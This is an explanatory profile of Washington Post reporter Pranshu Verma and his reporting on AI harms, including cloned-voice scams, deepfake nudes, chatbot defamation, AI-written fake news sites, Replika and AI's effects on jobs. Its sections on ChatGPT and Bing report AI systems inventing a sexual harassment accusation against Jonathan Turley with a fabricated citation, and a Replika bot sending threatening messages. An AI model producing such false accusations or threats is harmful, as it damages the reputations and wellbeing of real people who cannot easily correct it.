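# Pranshu Verma's Washington Post reporting on AI harms and military uses of AI

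## Who is Pranshu Verma, and what has he covered?

Pranshu Verma is a reporter at The Washington Post, best known for stories about people harmed or impersonated by artificial intelligence. In 2023, he and Will Oremus reported that a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor, Jonathan Turley, of sexual harassment. Verma joined the Post's technology desk in 2022 and became its New Delhi bureau chief in 2025. He lost that job in the mass layoff of February 2026. Since August 2026 he has covered defense technology, meaning the software, drones, sensors and weapons that companies, many of them young, develop for armed forces.

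A few terms recur in Verma's AI stories. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in large collections of examples. A language model is a system trained to predict text, which lets it write and answer questions but does not ensure that its output is true. The kind of chatbot Verma wrote about uses a language model to converse in ordinary language. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, sometimes with an invented source. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Voice cloning, which uses a sample of a person's voice to make synthetic speech that sounds like them, is one way to produce a deepfake.

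### Career and changes of beat

Journalism was Verma's second career. He moved to Delaware from India, where his father had been a journalist. He earned a finance degree from the University of Delaware in 2009 and helped manage the AmeriCorps service programs for the Philadelphia mayor's office. In 2019, he earned a master's degree in journalism from Columbia University. These details come from a memo by five Post editors announcing his hiring, which Roush (2022) published on the trade site Talking Biz News in *Washington Posts hires Verma to cover innovations*.

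Before he covered technology, Verma was a fellow at The Philadelphia Inquirer, where he reported that the city's jail was releasing thousands of prisoners late at night without their belongings. When Post editors introduced him as a new colleague, they wrote that this coverage brought immediate reform of the release procedures, though they were not neutral judges of its effect. The subject, a routine procedure that hurt people with little power to object, is similar to those he later found in AI.

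During a fellowship in The New York Times's Washington bureau, Verma covered diplomacy and internet freedom. He profiled targets of the Trump administration's sanctions and documented attempts to defund a prominent group that works on internet access around the world. He moved to The Boston Globe in 2021 to cover the city's start-ups, and became a founding co-anchor of its technology newsletter, Innovation Beat. He wrote about companies working on climate change, cybersecurity and health, and about the technology industry's slow progress on racial equality.

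The Washington Post hired Verma to cover "innovations", and he started on March 14, 2022. The editors did not mention AI in their memo, but the beat was broad enough to include ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. In March 2024, the Post still listed him as "Innovations Reporter" on the agenda of a technology conference.

In January 2025, the Post announced his move to New Delhi. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV's *Who Is Pranshu Verma, Washington Post New Delhi Bureau Chief*, he started as bureau chief in May and led coverage of India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Bhutan. On February 4, 2026, the Post laid off about a third of its newsroom, including almost all of its international correspondents, according to the Indian news site ThePrint's *Delhi bureau chief among 300 journalists fired by Washington Post* (2026). Verma wrote on X that he was among those laid off,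 that he was "heartbroken", and that running the bureau had been an honor. ThePrint put his time in the job at roughly seven months, but NDTV's starting date would make it nine.

The executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that day that the smaller paper would concentrate on subjects including national security and technology. Verma's current beat combines the two, so his return fits the plan under which the Post had let him go.

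How Verma returned to the Post is undocumented. The Post began to reverse some of its cuts within weeks, and *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes the process. Roughly 350 staff members had received severance offers in February. In March, editors started asking some of them to resume their duties through July, an arrangement their union called a "delayed layoff". By April 21, fifteen members of the newsroom union had received such offers, and the Post had rehired at least three people full-time. An editor told CJR that one reason was that so many others had quit after the layoffs that the newsroom had more vacancies than it expected. Laid-off staff who did not return went onto a rehiring list for a year, which gave them a claim, by seniority, to the same or comparable jobs.

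CJR named five journalists who had returned in some capacity, including Gerry Shih, Verma's predecessor in New Delhi, but not Verma. The February announcement did not necessarily end anyone's employment immediately. Another laid-off journalist asked CJR for anonymity because the Post counted them as an employee until April.

On August 19, Roush (2026) reported the new appointment in *Washington Post taps Verma to cover defense tech*. He described Verma as having been New Delhi bureau chief "for the past year" and did not mention the layoff. Taken literally, the phrase suggests that Verma had never left, but it may only be a loose summary of his last title. The timing could also suggest that he had never left. The delayed layoffs ran through July, and a union organizer told CJR that people working under them had heard they would move into any suitable job that opened over the summer, though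 a Post spokesperson said the paper had promised nothing. The dates would also fit a hire from the rehiring list or an ordinary application.

### The Disinfo Lab investigation and the Pulitzer credit

NDTV's profile correctly describes Verma as a 2024 finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting, although the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page credits the staff of The Washington Post. The Post was recognized for an investigation of how India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and his Hindu nationalist allies used social media to spread hatred and pressed American technology companies to comply. The staff of The New York Times won the prize. Verma wrote one of the nominated stories with Shih and Clara Ence Morse, and the Post published it on December 10, 2023. On a conference stage three months later, he credited Shih, Joseph Menn and other colleagues with leading the series. NDTV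 also lists a citation from the Overseas Press Club and an honorable mention from the Society of Publishers in Asia, but doesn't name the work that earned them.

The December story is also his clearest work on covert influence outside AI. It covers the Disinfo Lab, which had published long dossiers on Modi's critics in the United States since 2020. The dossiers mixed facts from public records with unsupported claims, and they always described much the same plot, in which Pakistani intelligence, the Muslim Brotherhood and the financier George Soros were paying activists, researchers and members of Congress to undermine India. The group presented itself as independent and unbiased, but Shih, Morse and Verma reported that an Indian intelligence officer, Lt. Col. Dibya Satpathy, had set it up in mid-2020 and ran it, at one point with about a dozen contractors in a New Delhi office.

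That central claim rests on three people who had worked at the organization or knew how it began, and who spoke anonymously. Other evidence supports it indirectly. Four journalists recalled a national security official who introduced himself as "Shakti" and offered them access and story ideas, and they recognized Satpathy when the reporters showed them photographs. Bruno Maçães, a former Portuguese diplomat, shared screenshots of documents that a "Shakti" had forwarded to him. The landlord confirmed that the office had operated under the name of a social media marketing company. This evidence makes it more likely that Satpathy did covert press work under a false name, but the claim that he controlled the Disinfo Lab still depends on the three sources. The organization denied any link to a government agency or its personnel, and Satpathy did not respond.

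The evidence for how the dossiers spread after publication is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an anonymous source. The Post analyzed nearly 100,000 reposts of the group's material on X and identified the 250 most-followed accounts behind them. Thirty-five belonged to current or former officials of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), 14 to government or military leaders, 61 to journalists, authors and other commentators, and 140 to influencers. The reporters did not claim that these people knew of an intelligence connection, and three of those they reached said they were unfamiliar with the group's background. The Indian magazine Frontline summarized the investigation soon afterwards and repeated the denial, but added no new evidence about who ran the group.

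### How he reports

The same story shows how Verma usually builds a piece, although with three bylines nobody outside the Post can tell who did which part. (Morse and Verma worked from Washington, and Shih's section of the byline carries the New Delhi dateline.)

In early 2021, the Disinfo Lab's first major dossier, nearly 100 pages long, targeted Pieter Friedrich, a journalist and activist in California. The group took his employment history from state records, published his parents' names, and alleged that he had ties to Sikh separatists and Pakistani intelligence. Police in New Delhi handed out the dossier at a news conference. Friedrich told the Post that many of the personal details were true, but that the allegations about Pakistan and about stirring up a riot were made up. He also said he had feared for his safety.

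Besides that case, the article presents the repost analysis, which shows that the dossiers reached far beyond one victim, and cites outside specialists. Sumit Ganguly of Indiana University said that intelligence agencies routinely undermine foreign governments, but that smearing American critics and civil society groups would cross a line. Joyojeet Pal of the University of Michigan put the group in the context of an Indian right wing that was learning to influence opinion abroad. The article then gives the accused organization's reply at some length.

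In the AI stories, the party responding is usually a technology company, and a test of its product can serve the same purpose as the repost count here. In either kind of story, a case like Friedrich's proves that a harm happened to someone, but showing how common it is takes documents or data, which vary a good deal from story to story.

### What he has said about AI himself

Verma has spoken about AI in public a few times, mostly to explain his reporting. On March 19, 2023, he was the guest on Slate's *When A.I. Steals Your Voice*, a podcast episode about cloned voices. A fuller record comes from a panel on elections at a Post technology conference, held on March 21, 2024, according to *6 takeaways from The Washington Post Futurist Tech Summit in D.C*, a write-up by Mozilla, the sponsor. Washington Post Live, the paper's events division, released the discussion as a podcast.

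Verma began by cautioning that reporters were still working out how large AI's effect would be. In his view, deepfakes had become cheap and easy enough for anyone to make. His examples were a robocall in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, a Moldovan politician who appeared to endorse a pro-Putin party, a Bangladeshi opposition lawmaker shown in a bikini, and a fake recording in Slovakia about raising the price of beer. He did not think states were behind most of these. He said the person responsible was often a lone political operative and might be a bored teenager. The danger was that a convincing fake released at the right moment could spread before fact-checkers could debunk it.

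Verma spent longer on the reverse problem, the "liar's dividend", a term he said he had learned from his colleague Drew Harwell. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a true recording as fake. Verma said Donald Trump had done this with an advertisement that a hostile group had made from his real gaffes at events reporters had attended. He asked the audience to imagine Trump making the same claim about the "Access Hollywood" tape. Cases from Taiwan and India were less clear. In Taiwan, a lawmaker's allies said footage of him entering a hotel with a woman who was not his wife was a deepfake, and Verma said he did not know whether it was. Verma expected such doubt to be among the biggest effects of AI on that year's elections.

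Verma was less precise about India than the reporting he was describing. He said the Post's series showed that the BJP was "uniquely adept" at using social media and artificial intelligence to sow discord. But one of the nominated stories, Shih's account of the party's WhatsApp campaign in the state of Karnataka, describes 150,000 workers passing messages through group chats, which a former campaign manager called mostly manual labor. Verma focused more on AI when he discussed the coming national election. He predicted a flood of AI-made memes and mentioned one use that he called a utility, translating Modi's voice into languages Modi does not speak.

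All of this concerns deception that was already happening. On that stage, Verma took no position on whether AI companies should slow down, what governments should require of them, or whether more capable systems might escape human control. He has said little about his views on AI risk in this wider sense.

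## What did he find about deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbot errors?

Most of Verma's AI stories from 2023 and early 2024 begin with one person who has lost money, their reputation or control over how their face is used. The evidence linking the loss to AI is stronger in some stories than in others. ChatGPT's accusation against Jonathan Turley was preserved as text that other people could check, while the evidence for the phone scams is frightened relatives' memories of a voice.

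### Cloned voices

Ruth Card, 73, of Regina, Saskatchewan, got a call from a man who sounded just like her grandson Brandon. He said he was in jail without a wallet or phone and needed bail money. Card and her husband withdrew 3,000 Canadian dollars, the daily maximum, and hurried to a second branch for more. A bank manager there stopped them before they lost any money. Card said he told them another customer had received a similar call and learned the voice was fake.

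In *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (The Washington Post, 2023), Verma reported that Benjamin Perkin's parents lost money to a phone scam. A supposed lawyer told them that their son had killed an American diplomat in a car accident, then put on a man who sounded like him. Hours later the lawyer asked for C$21,000 (about US$15,400) before a court date that day. The parents found the call odd, but they collected cash from several banks and sent it through a bitcoin terminal. That night their real son called for a casual chat.

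Hany Farid, who teaches digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that voice-cloning software analyzes what makes a voice distinctive, including age, gender and accent, and searches a large database for similar voices to predict how the person would sound. It then re-creates the pitch, timbre and individual sounds, and the user types the words for it to say. Farid said this had taken a lot of audio a year or two earlier, but 30 seconds from a TikTok video was now enough. One company, ElevenLabs, offered the service free or for $5 to $330 a month. After people used its tool to imitate celebrities, the company said it would stop free users from creating custom voices and release a detector for AI-made audio.

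Neither family could prove that a machine had made the voice. Card's evidence was the banker's remark about somebody else's call. Perkin had posted YouTube videos about snowmobiling, which could have supplied a sample of his voice, but he did not know where the scammers got one. Verma cited no recording or forensic test in either case. A good mimic might also fool a panicking parent, though Card said the caller's account "wasn't a very convincing story".

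The article's national figures on impersonation fraud also don't show how much of it AI caused, because they don't separate cloned voices from ordinary impersonation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 36,000 reports in 2022 of swindlers posing as friends or family. Over 5,100 of those cases happened by phone, with losses above $11 million, or roughly $2,200 per case.

Verma's explanation of why victims rarely recover their money is better supported. Callers can be anywhere in the world, so investigators may struggle to work out which agency has jurisdiction. Police departments with few fraud specialists favor cases they can solve, and victims often have no leads to give them. Perkin's family reported the theft to Canada's federal authorities but recovered none of the money. The FTC's Will Maxson advised people to put such a call on hold and call the relative separately.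 He added that scammers can fake the number that appears on a call.

### Fake nudes and borrowed faces

On November 5, 2023, the Post published *AI fake nudes are booming. It's ruining real teens' lives*. The University of Illinois's Siebel School, whose professor Gang Wang explained the technology to the newspaper, credited the story to the Post without naming a reporter. The article reported that the number of fake nudes on the ten leading sites for such material had risen 290 percent since 2018. This figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because users could have targeted more women or made more pictures of the same celebrities.

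The article's cases included schoolgirls and the YouTube personality Gabi Belle. The best-documented school case of that autumn came from Almendralejo, Spain, where dozens of girls reported that AI-made nude images of them were circulating on phones. According to *Reconceptualising the Digital Gender Divide, Accommodating New Forms of Virtual Gender-Based Violence*, a court later found 15 schoolchildren guilty of 20 counts of child pornography and 20 of crimes against moral integrity. They received a year's probation with classes on sex education and gender equality. Spain had no law specifically on AI-made sexual images, so prosecutors used older offenses.

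Scientific American's *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It's No Joke* explained in 2024 that the U.S. federal definition of child sexual abuse material already covered pictures altered to show a recognizable child in a sexually explicit pose. School officials in one Seattle suburb still saw no need to call the police, because the images were fake. In Miami, however, police arrested two boys aged 13 and 14, who faced felony charges.

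Adults had weaker protection. The Markup's *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (2025) reported that by 2025 every state had a law against distributing authentic intimate images without consent, and that President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act that year. The Act also covers AI-made images. Covered platforms must remove a qualifying image within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2026, American, French and Italian authorities used the Act to seize two sites that hosted thousands of fake nudes of famous women, according to the OECD's *US and International Authorities Seize Deepfake Porn Sites Targeting Famous Women* (2026).

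These measures cover the people who post the images and the sites that carry them. The companies that make the tools face much less regulation. In Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), an interviewee said in January that no law required guardrails on the software. Plaintiffs are testing whether they can sue these companies under older laws. Also in January, one woman filed a class action alleging that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualized images from photos she had posted, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

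Surveys now give a better idea of how common the problem is than a count of ten websites could, though they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 percent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites American research in which one in ten minors knew of cases where friends or classmates had made deepfake nudes of other children. The first figure is closer to a rate of victimization, because all the students at a school may know of the same notorious case.

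The most recent figures come from a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Fowler described it in July 2026 in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, written for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Eight percent of the teenagers said they had made AI sexual content (11 percent of boys and 4 percent of girls). Forty-four percent had seen sexual content they believed to be AI-made, and nearly a quarter of those, or about one in ten of all the teenagers, said it showed them or someone they knew. The figures depend on the teenagers' ability to recognize AI images, and some of what they made may not have shown a real person. The lead researcher, Supreet Mann, thought embarrassment might have made the totals too low.

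In March 2024 Verma and a Post colleague, Nitasha Tiku, reported a commercial use of the same technology: advertisements that cloned women's faces without their permission. A law on intimate images doesn't help a woman whose face is used in a fake endorsement that isn't sexual. Some later cases involve both commercial use and sexual images. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) describes a lawsuit against men who allegedly turned women's photographs into AI pornography personas. One plaintiff, MG, was a personal assistant and part-time waitress in Scottsdale, Arizona, who had posted pictures of ordinary outings and did not want to be famous.

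### ChatGPT and Jonathan Turley

The Turley story began when Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was studying libel by chatbots, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He asked for at least five examples, with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT gave five, but three appeared to be false, citing articles that the Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times had never published.

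One of the three named Turley. ChatGPT wrote that a former student at Georgetown University had accused him of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska, and it cited a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018. Turley (2023), in *Defamed by ChatGPT*, replied that he had never taught at Georgetown, had never taken students on a trip in 35 years of teaching, and had never faced such an accusation. Verma and Oremus reported in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) that the cited article did not exist. The only Post story they found from that month that mentioned Turley was about the lawyer Michael Avenatti, a former student of Turley's.

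The answer shows how a hallucination comes about. Volokh had asked for five cases, each with a quotation. The model filled in that format with a university, a professor, a complaint and some quoted words, which newspaper reports of harassment usually contain. Turley is a law professor who is often in the news, which probably made his name a plausible choice. The system never looked up whether he worked at Georgetown or whether the article was real. It predicted the date and the quotation, which look like evidence for the accusation, in the same way as the rest of the answer.

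Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California and Microsoft, calls such invented references "hallucitations". A journalist had contacted her after ChatGPT recommended her as a source and listed an article, with title, date and quotes, that she had never written.

The reporters then ran Volokh's exact query. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer, citing its content policy. Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, repeated the accusation. It cited, among other sources, an op-ed that Turley had published in USA Today that Monday to describe and deny what ChatGPT had produced. The Post concluded that coverage of the first mistake appeared to have led to the second. A single query cannot rule out that GPT-4 would have invented the story anyway, but the citation makes the Post's explanation more likely.

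In Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him*, Joe Patrice objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a chatbot asked for five examples will deliver five, even if it has to make one up. He also wondered how many queries Volokh had tried before he got a false answer. His criticism is fair as a point about frequency, because three bad answers out of five, from a prompt written by someone studying libel, don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong in everyday use. It is weaker as a defense of the product, since people ask for five examples all the time and nothing in Volokh's wording invited fiction. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reports that the outlet asked the same question and also received five accusations with newspaper citations. In another test, described on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh asked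 for six real crimes by real law professors, and at least four of the answers seemed to be invented.

ChatGPT later stopped discussing Turley at all. In late 2024, 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that any prompt containing his name produced an error message and ended the chat, as did any prompt naming Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. Turley said that he had not sued OpenAI, that the company had never contacted him, and that he did not know why his name was blocked. If the block was meant as a remedy, it was crude, because it suppressed true statements about him along with false ones. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, called the result "cyber-erasure".

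### Who answers for a chatbot's falsehood

Verma and Oremus found in 2023 that nobody knew how judges would treat such a case. Experts could not say whether Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post, would cover text that a company's own chatbot had composed. A plaintiff would also probably need to show that a reader had believed the falsehood and acted on it. Shabbi Khan, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, thought companies might avoid lawsuits because many false statements would do too little damage to justify one.

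Whether a false AI claim caused harm has since mattered in court. There had been at least six American defamation cases over AI output in the two years to November 2025, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected one of them, which the radio host Mark Walters had brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about Walters, but the journalist had not believed it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. On that reasoning Turley would have had a difficult case too, since the researcher who received the accusation against him checked it and found it false.

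Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in the state, for deceptive practices. Unlike Walters, Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it wants more than $100 million. A federal court returned the case to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the mistake, but a search on November 11, 2025, eight months after the complaint about the error, still turned up a statement that the company faced such a suit. This case doesn't show how often current systems invent facts.

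The activist Robby Starbuck has got further than anyone else in suing an AI company in an American court. He settled with Meta in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI hallucinations amount to defamation, who's liable?*. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let him proceed with a lawsuit against Google over false sexual assault accusations that he attributes to its former chatbot, Bard. She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026), but has not decided whether Google is liable.

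In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews. It held that such statements lack the free speech protection a person's opinions may have, because an algorithm produces them. Security Management reported that Google would appeal.

Volokh thought the companies' standard warnings that a chatbot can be wrong were a good idea but unlikely to be much of a defense in these cases. He made this point in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*, published the day Verma's story appeared.

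### Fake news sites

In December 2023 Verma reported on websites that publish false articles written by AI. Anyone can read these articles, whereas a chatbot's false accusation is at first seen by only one person. NewsGuard, an American organization that tracks misinformation, had counted 49 such sites earlier that year and now counted more than 600.

AFP's *Proliferating 'news' sites spew AI-generated fake stories* shows how NewsGuard identified one such site, Global Village Space, which had published a false story about a psychiatrist to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. NewsGuard scanned the site for chatbot error messages, which careless publishers leave in the text, and noticed that the story resembled a satirical article from 2010. When its analyst McKenzie Sadeghi had ChatGPT rewrite the satire as ordinary news, the result was very similar to the site's story. This is good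 circumstantial evidence, but NewsGuard's count of such sites has a weakness, because publishers who delete the error messages are harder to catch.

The bigger weakness is that the number of sites doesn't measure how many people read them or whether anyone was persuaded. Six hundred sites with almost no visitors could matter less than one popular account on X. NewsGuard's total had reached 1,121 by November 2024, and its *Watch Out* put the odds that a self-described local news site is fake at better than even. That calculation counts an abandoned content farm the same as a city newspaper. NewsGuard's account of the business is more persuasive. The sites employ no reporters and charge no subscription, so automated advertising can make them profitable. That motive isn't political, whereas the AI news presenters Verma later reported on served the Islamic State.

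### Replika

Verma's 2023 story about Replika, a companion chatbot, describes how users were hurt partly because they liked the product. Post Reports, the paper's podcast, credits him with the interviews. T.J. Arriaga, a 40-year-old musician in California, had designed a Replika he called Phaedra, confided in it about the deaths of his mother and sister, and exchanged sexual messages with it. After complaints that the bots were sexually aggressive, Luka, the company behind the app, issued an update that curbed sexual conversation. Arriaga told The Washington Post that the change was "that feeling of loss again".

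Tine Wagner, a homemaker in Germany, had "married" her chatbot in 2021 while remaining married to her husband. She knew it was "a sophisticated word generator", but she still deleted it after the update. L.C. Kent, a survivor of domestic violence, had the opposite complaint. He said he had avoided sexual use and trained his bot to respond in ways he liked, but in 2021 it produced threats that reminded him of former partners. His case helps explain why Luka acted, while Arriaga's and Wagner's show what users lost in the update.

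Luka's co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda, called the users upset by the update a "vocal minority", but three interviews are too few to settle whether they were. Replika claimed 2 million users at the time, of whom 250,000 paid, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), and payment unlocked the romantic features. In February 2023 Italy had banned the app from processing its residents' data, partly over the risk to children, but Kuyda said the update was unrelated and aimed at safety.

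Luka soon restored erotic chat, but only for existing customers, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had asked Verma what happens when a private company owns someone's best friend or spouse. Luka could alter Replika users' relationships overnight and then change them back.

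## What did he report about AI's effects on jobs, electricity and water?

Checking ChatGPT's claims about Turley was easier than finding out why an employer let somebody go or how much water it took to produce one chatbot reply. Verma's stories on work and resources therefore rely more on estimates and on what the people involved believed.

### Software that helps choose whom to lay off

*AI is starting to pick who gets laid off*, Verma's February 2023 story in the Washington Post, reported that large companies already used software to build a "skills inventory", a database that links employees' experience and certifications to high performance in each kind of job. Managers used it to match people to projects. Joseph Fuller of Harvard's business school told Verma that the same tools could help in layoffs, because that is where companies keep a real record of people's skills. Google had cut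 12,000 jobs early that year, and hundreds of former employees gathered in an online chatroom, where one wondered whether a "mindless algorithm" had chosen who was laid off. Google said there was "no algorithm involved", and Verma offered no evidence that there was.

Brian Westfall, an analyst at the software review site Capterra, explained how this could go wrong. Some human-resources programs estimate which employees are "flight risks", meaning likely to quit. If a company discriminates against nonwhite employees, more of them leave. A program that has no data on the discrimination may then rate the remaining nonwhite employees as flight risks and suggest cutting more of them.

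The story also cited a January 2023 Capterra survey of 300 human-resources leaders at US companies, in which 98 percent said they would rely at least somewhat on software and algorithms to reduce labor costs if a recession came that year. The question was hypothetical, and anyone who planned to look up performance scores in an ordinary program could truthfully say yes. The figure therefore shows that these leaders were willing to use software, but not that an algorithm had chosen anyone to lay off. Marketplace's *Algorithms may start deciding who gets fired* (2023) reported that no employer had disclosed using one for its recent layoffs.

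HR Dive described a 2026 survey of 1,000 US managers. One in four said they used AI to help decide layoffs "often or all the time", and 17% said they often or always let it decide unsupervised. Everyone in the sample already used AI at work, so these shares don't apply to managers in general.

### Workers replaced by chatbots

Verma and De Vynck (2023), in *ChatGPT took their jobs. Now they walk dogs and fix air conditioners*, reported on Olivia Lipkin, 25, who was the only writer at a San Francisco start-up when ChatGPT came out. Over the next few months her assignments dwindled, and managers began calling her "Olivia/ChatGPT" on Slack. In April 2023 the company let her go without explanation. She then found messages in which managers wrote that using ChatGPT was cheaper than paying a writer. When the article was published, she was about to start work as a dog walker.

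Eric Fein, 34, of Bloomingdale, Illinois, charged $60 an hour for writing that ranged from descriptions of bath mats to websites for cannabis companies. His ten ongoing contracts brought in half his annual income. In March his largest client told him it was switching to ChatGPT, and the other nine then canceled for the same reason. Fein said the clients accepted that the chatbot couldn't match his work but told him it was far cheaper. One of them disliked the results and rehired him, but that wasn't enough to support his family, so he enrolled in courses to become a heating and air-conditioning technician.

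Fein's case is better evidence of replacement by AI than Lipkin's, because his clients told him why they were leaving, while Lipkin had to infer the reason from the messages. That inference is reasonable, but a start-up with one writer might have cut the job anyway.

By October 2023 the Post had also published an employer's account of replacing staff with a chatbot. News India Times reprinted it as *ChatGPT provided better customer service than his staff. He fired them*, but the reprint names no reporter, so Verma's part in it is unconfirmed. Suumit Shah, who runs the India-based e-commerce platform Dukaan, used ChatGPT to improve the company's support chatbot, Lina, and trained Lina largely on help-center articles. In December 2022 he let the chatbot handle nearly all customer messages, and by June he had fired 27 agents.

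Shah's motive is clear, but his figures for the savings differ. He told the Post that the bot cost 1 percent of what he had paid the support team, whereas according to Fortune (2023), he had said on X that July that support costs had fallen by 85 percent. The figures may measure different things, since he said he had cut 90 percent of the team and presumably still paid the rest. He also had a commercial reason to advertise the savings, because he was selling a version of the chatbot to other companies.

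Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, offered a more hopeful view in the story, saying that many companies were giving call center agents AI tools instead of replacing them. In his study of more than 5,000 agents, the tools raised productivity by 14 percent, and novices gained the most. But Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University warned that employers would have less reason to pay for experience if novices could perform like experienced agents.

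### The evidence on AI and employment

These cases show that some employers replaced people with chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release and accepted worse writing to save money. To find out how many employers did this, and whether hiring at other companies made up for the lost jobs, researchers need records on many workers, both in jobs AI can do and in jobs it can't.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It ranked occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of tasks that a language model could do or help with. It found no widespread loss of jobs, but between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was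 therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so Lipkin's case and those of Shah's agents are not typical of what has happened since. A reporter can document a canceled contract more easily than a job offer that was never made. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School made a comment in the copywriters story that has held up better. He compared AI to "a high-end intern" and said the jobs under threat were entry-level ones that lead to something else.

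Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Iscenko and Millet, who showed that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, at about the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply. Many of these occupations are in industries that are sensitive to rates, such as finance and information. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present their finding as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

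Results from Denmark, where researchers can link AI use to official employment records, are mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and that workers reported being more productive. But they found no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed companies that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier path. By late 2025, employment at those companies had fallen 11 percent further behind than at companies without AI. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, again through reduced hiring. The two findings may be compatible, because an average over all workplaces could easily hide a drop confined to small firms.

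Studies of new US graduates also appear to conflict. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But the Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings were 13 percent lower for graduates in the most AI-exposed majors. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. The studies could both be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, and worse outcomes in a few majors may not show up in figures for all graduates.

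AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may be adding to the pressure. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated companies' exposure to agents from how closely their share prices moved with weekly agent use. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months, mainly for non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and not every posting leads to a hire, but the pattern by seniority matches the payroll data.

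Most likely, AI has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations, while most people already in those jobs have kept them. That conclusion covers the United States and Denmark. According to the Post's story about Shah, the danger is greatest in countries such as India and the Philippines, where outsourcing employs millions.

### Arizona's data centers and the Navajo Nation

In a December 2024 story for the Post, Verma contrasted Arizona's rush to supply data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, with the situation of Thomasina Nez, who lives without electricity in Cameron, on Navajo Nation land. Nez boils water on a propane stove for a hot shower and lives apart from her teenage children so that they have power for their schoolwork. The story also appeared in Data Center Knowledge as *In the Shadows of Arizona’s Data Center Boom, Thousands Live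 Without Power* (2024).

These homes were without grid power long before the boom. In 1966 the federal government banned development in the area because of a land dispute between the Navajo and Hopi tribes, and it lifted the ban only in 2009. Since then, a patchwork of federal and tribal agencies has made connections slow and expensive. Gayle Payton, whose lungs are fragile after a coronavirus infection, can't run oxygen equipment on her small generator. In 2019 the utility Arizona Public Service put the cost of connecting her home at $39,895, plus $4,000 for a feasibility study. She lives on $900 a month, so the total is about four years of her income.

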